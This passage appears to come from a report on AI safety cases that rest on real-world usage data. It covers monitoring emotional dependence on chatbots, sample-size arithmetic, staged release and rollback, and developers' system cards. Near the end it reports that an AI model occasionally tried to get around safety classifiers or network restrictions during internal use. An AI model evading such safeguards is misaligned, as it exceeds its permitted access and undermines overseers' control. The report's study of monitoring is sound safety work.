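| Evidence | Trial questionnaires, a comparison of volunteers' usage with other people's, and monthly usage monitoring |
| Assumptions | People answer honestly, and those without memory don't get it from another company's chatbot |
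| Indicator | The share of conversations with signs that someone regrets acting on the assistant's advice |
| Threshold | A statistically significant rise above the rate at launch, in a sample large enough to notice a doubling |
| Response | Stop giving memory to new users, check the labels and repeat the questionnaires. If the claim fails, turn memory off |

The argument is that the trial shows how memory affected one group, the second sub-claim extends the result to everyone else, and the third extends it to the present. The developer should write this argument down. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template that places evidence beneath a claim with no argument between them.

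If dependence scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and memory has no effect, the trial needs about 1,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.1. Testing the claim about the heaviest tenth of users requires about 1,000 more of those users in each half, so the developer has to recruit them specially.

The indicator should rise if people let the assistant make more of their personal decisions, and a rise would be a reason to doubt the third sub-claim. But it doesn't measure dependence itself, and somebody can become attached to an assistant without regretting anything, so the developer should also repeat the questionnaires every six months, even when the indicator stays level. For comparison, the developer could keep memory switched off for a small random group of users who have agreed to this.

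In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim. One defeater here is that the people most affected by memory may leave the trial. If the scores of 50 of the 1,000 people with memory rise by two points and those people then drop out, the average for all 1,000 has risen by 0.1 points, but the people who remain may show no change. The developer could pay people to answer the final questionnaire even if they have stopped using the assistant.

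People in the group without memory may also switch to a rival chatbot that has it. Both groups might then become equally dependent, which would make memory look harmless, so the final questionnaire should ask about other products. The developer might also update the model and make it warmer, and then the trial would have tested an assistant that is no longer in use.

The developer is unlikely to think of every defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends explicitly assigning outsiders to find flaws. Clymer and colleagues suggest that auditors review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But a psychologist with access to the trial data could find many of the same flaws without writing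 a full opposing case.

If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the three sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, she should be only about 73% sure that all three hold. To be 95% sure, she would need more than 98% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues found that, in part of a safety case about cyberattacks, seven components each needed 99.3% confidence for an overall figure of 95%.

The second sub-claim is probably the weakest, because people who volunteer for a study may differ from those who don't in ways that usage logs can't show. The developer could strengthen it with a second trial that recruits people differently. But if both trials used the same flawed questionnaire, their agreement would add little support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering shared causes of failure.

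### How many conversations the indicator needs

Anthropic's disempowerment study found signs of actual action distortion, mostly regret, in 0.018% of conversations. If the developer starts from a similar rate, it needs a large sample to notice a change. The number of conversations it needs in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly report a change 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a change of the chosen size.

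The developer needs about 131,000 conversations per period to detect a doubling from 0.018% to 0.036%, which means distinguishing about 24 cases from about 47. It needs about 9 million per period to detect a 10% rise, from 0.018% to 0.0198%. Even two samples as large as Sharma and colleagues' 1.5 million conversations could reliably detect only a rise of about 26% or more.

The choice of sample therefore determines how much harm can go unnoticed. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, a doubling in the rate would add 18,000 cases of regret a day, and a 10% rise would add 1,800. The larger sample may be affordable. At Clio's 2024 prices, processing 9 million conversations would cost about $4,500, although rating them with a more capable model would cost more.

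Both sample sizes assume that every conversation is independent, but some people contribute several. Five conversations in which one man regrets leaving his job reveal less about the user base than five from different people. If the sample contains m conversations per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's conversations are, the developer must multiply its sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five conversations per person and a ρ of 0.1, this comes to 1.4. The developer would need about 183,000 conversations to detect a doubling and nearly 13 million to detect a 10% rise. It could avoid the problem by sampling one conversation per person, but this would give light users the same weight as heavy ones and so change what the rate measures.

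False positives further increase the number of conversations needed. With the error rates assumed earlier for the distorted-belief classifier, doubling the true rate would raise the observed rate only from about 0.066% to 0.082%, and detecting that increase would take about 444,000 conversations. OpenAI warns that when an event is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported figure significantly. The developer should therefore rule out a change in its labels before it treats a rise as real.

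Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If nothing changes, each monthly test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise, so twelve independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. That rate is tolerable if the first response to an alarm is only to stop enrolling new users and investigate, but a single alarm would be a poor reason to turn the feature off for everyone.

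### Evidence that arrives after exposure

By the time the indicator rises, some people have already acted on bad advice. Even a perfect monitoring system would have this weakness, because it can only record effects that have begun. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety cases, arguing that engineers consider an aircraft safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to decide during development how it responds when someone calls it their only friend.

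Usage monitoring can limit the number of people harmed if the developer releases a new feature gradually. Suppose that 50 million people use an assistant and that adding a memory feature would make 0.1% of them seriously dependent within six months. If everyone gets the feature at once, 50,000 people will become dependent before the six-month figures arrive, compared with 500 if a random 1% of users get it first.

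| Method | Who is exposed before the evidence arrives | What the developer can compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release by lottery | The first group | People with and without the feature, until everyone has it | Misses effects that appear only at full scale |
| Lasting comparison group | Nearly everyone | People with and without the feature, for as long as the group lasts | People in the group may use other products |
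| Rollback | Everyone who has the feature | The same people before and after the developer removes it | Some harm remains, and removing the feature may cause more |

A developer releasing a memory feature can give it to 1% of users at first, expand slowly, leave a small comparison group without it, and keep the ability to switch it off. If the developer does remove the feature, choosing at random which users lose it would help show whether the removal caused any change, since users may become less lonely in spring whether or not they keep it.

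Developers already use staged releases for other risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of the safety documents that companies publish with new models, describes starting with strict safeguards and adjusting them based on real use. The safeguards on the largest GPT-5.6 model blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. They also inconvenienced some legitimate users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company at first restricted its own staff's access to Astra, and that its monitoring system alerts people who can stop the model's work.

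Staged release works well for detecting hacking, because a break-in can become apparent within hours or days. For dependence, each stage would have to last for months, and rival companies might release the same feature to everybody in the meantime. For hiring, even a two-year stage could be too short.

Rollback is useful only for effects that people can reverse. Someone who has got used to asking an assistant before every email will probably manage without it after a few awkward weeks. A developer could check this by switching off the assistant for volunteers and giving them a questionnaire a month later. A false belief may last longer, even after the assistant stops agreeing with it. Rollback can't take back a message to a former partner or restore someone's savings, although the developer could pay compensation.

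Suddenly removing a feature can also hurt the most dependent users. Someone who talks to an assistant every night may feel she has lost a friend if it no longer remembers her. The developer should prepare for this before release, for example with a plan to reduce the feature gradually and tell users where they can get help.

Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. An experienced programmer who has stopped tracing faults by hand could probably relearn how to do it with practice. A firm that hires no trainees from 2027 to 2029 can start again in 2030, but if training takes five years, its next trainees won't qualify until 2035. It could hire qualified staff from elsewhere, but not if its competitors had also stopped hiring trainees.

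An institution can stop using AI for a task only while it still has people who can do the work. For example, a benefits office may be unable to stop using AI-drafted decisions if the last caseworkers who knew the rules have retired.

For effects that are hard to undo, a developer should set stricter thresholds and rely more on early signs than on final outcomes. To monitor effects on trainees, for example, it could track job adverts for junior posts each month instead of waiting for a shortage of experienced staff. Adverts are a less reliable measure, since a firm can advertise fewer posts and still fill as many, but they leave time to act.

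### What current system cards claim

OpenAI comes closest to basing a published safety claim on ordinary usage data. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, its largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the final reply with one from Sol, and had a model label the results. It used only text conversations from people who allow their data to improve OpenAI's models. It then forecast how often Sol would break OpenAI's rules. For harassment, the forecast was about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns.

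Compared with a simulation of GPT-5.5, sexual content that broke the rules rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and unacceptable replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the rate for sexual content was still low and the model met its "safety bar" in this area, but it didn't say what rate would have failed. It also used a significance level of 10% without correcting for the number of categories it tested, so if it compared two identical models on ten categories, about one would appear to have changed by chance.

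An advantage of the method is that later data can prove its forecast wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research behind it, explains that OpenAI can apply the same measurements after release and compare the results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

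This kind of simulation also can't test for dependence. It replaces one reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have said next, or whether she would have come back every night for six months.

For emotional reliance, OpenAI still depends on difficult test conversations, which can't show how often problems occur in actual use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update reduced the number of replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18.

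OpenAI published its weekly estimate of users with signs of heightened attachment on the same day as the 2025 addendum. That figure could serve as an indicator, but OpenAI set no threshold for it. The company had evidence that its model's replies had improved and an estimate of how many users might be attached to ChatGPT, but no argument connecting them to a claim about dependence.

Anthropic uses monitoring to support claims about how its models behave. It reported that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored inside the company. It gave the same upper limit for similar behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates come from actual use, but only by Anthropic's own systems and staff, and they measure the models' behaviour rather than effects on the people using them. The parts of Anthropic's August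 risk report that outsiders have reviewed concern misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

No developer appears to have published a safety case that relies on usage data for a claim about jobs, dependence or delegation. OpenAI already has most of what it would need to make such a case about dependence, including a weekly estimate of attachment and the ability to switch features off for randomly chosen accounts. It would have to add a comparison group, a questionnaire and a threshold at which it would act.
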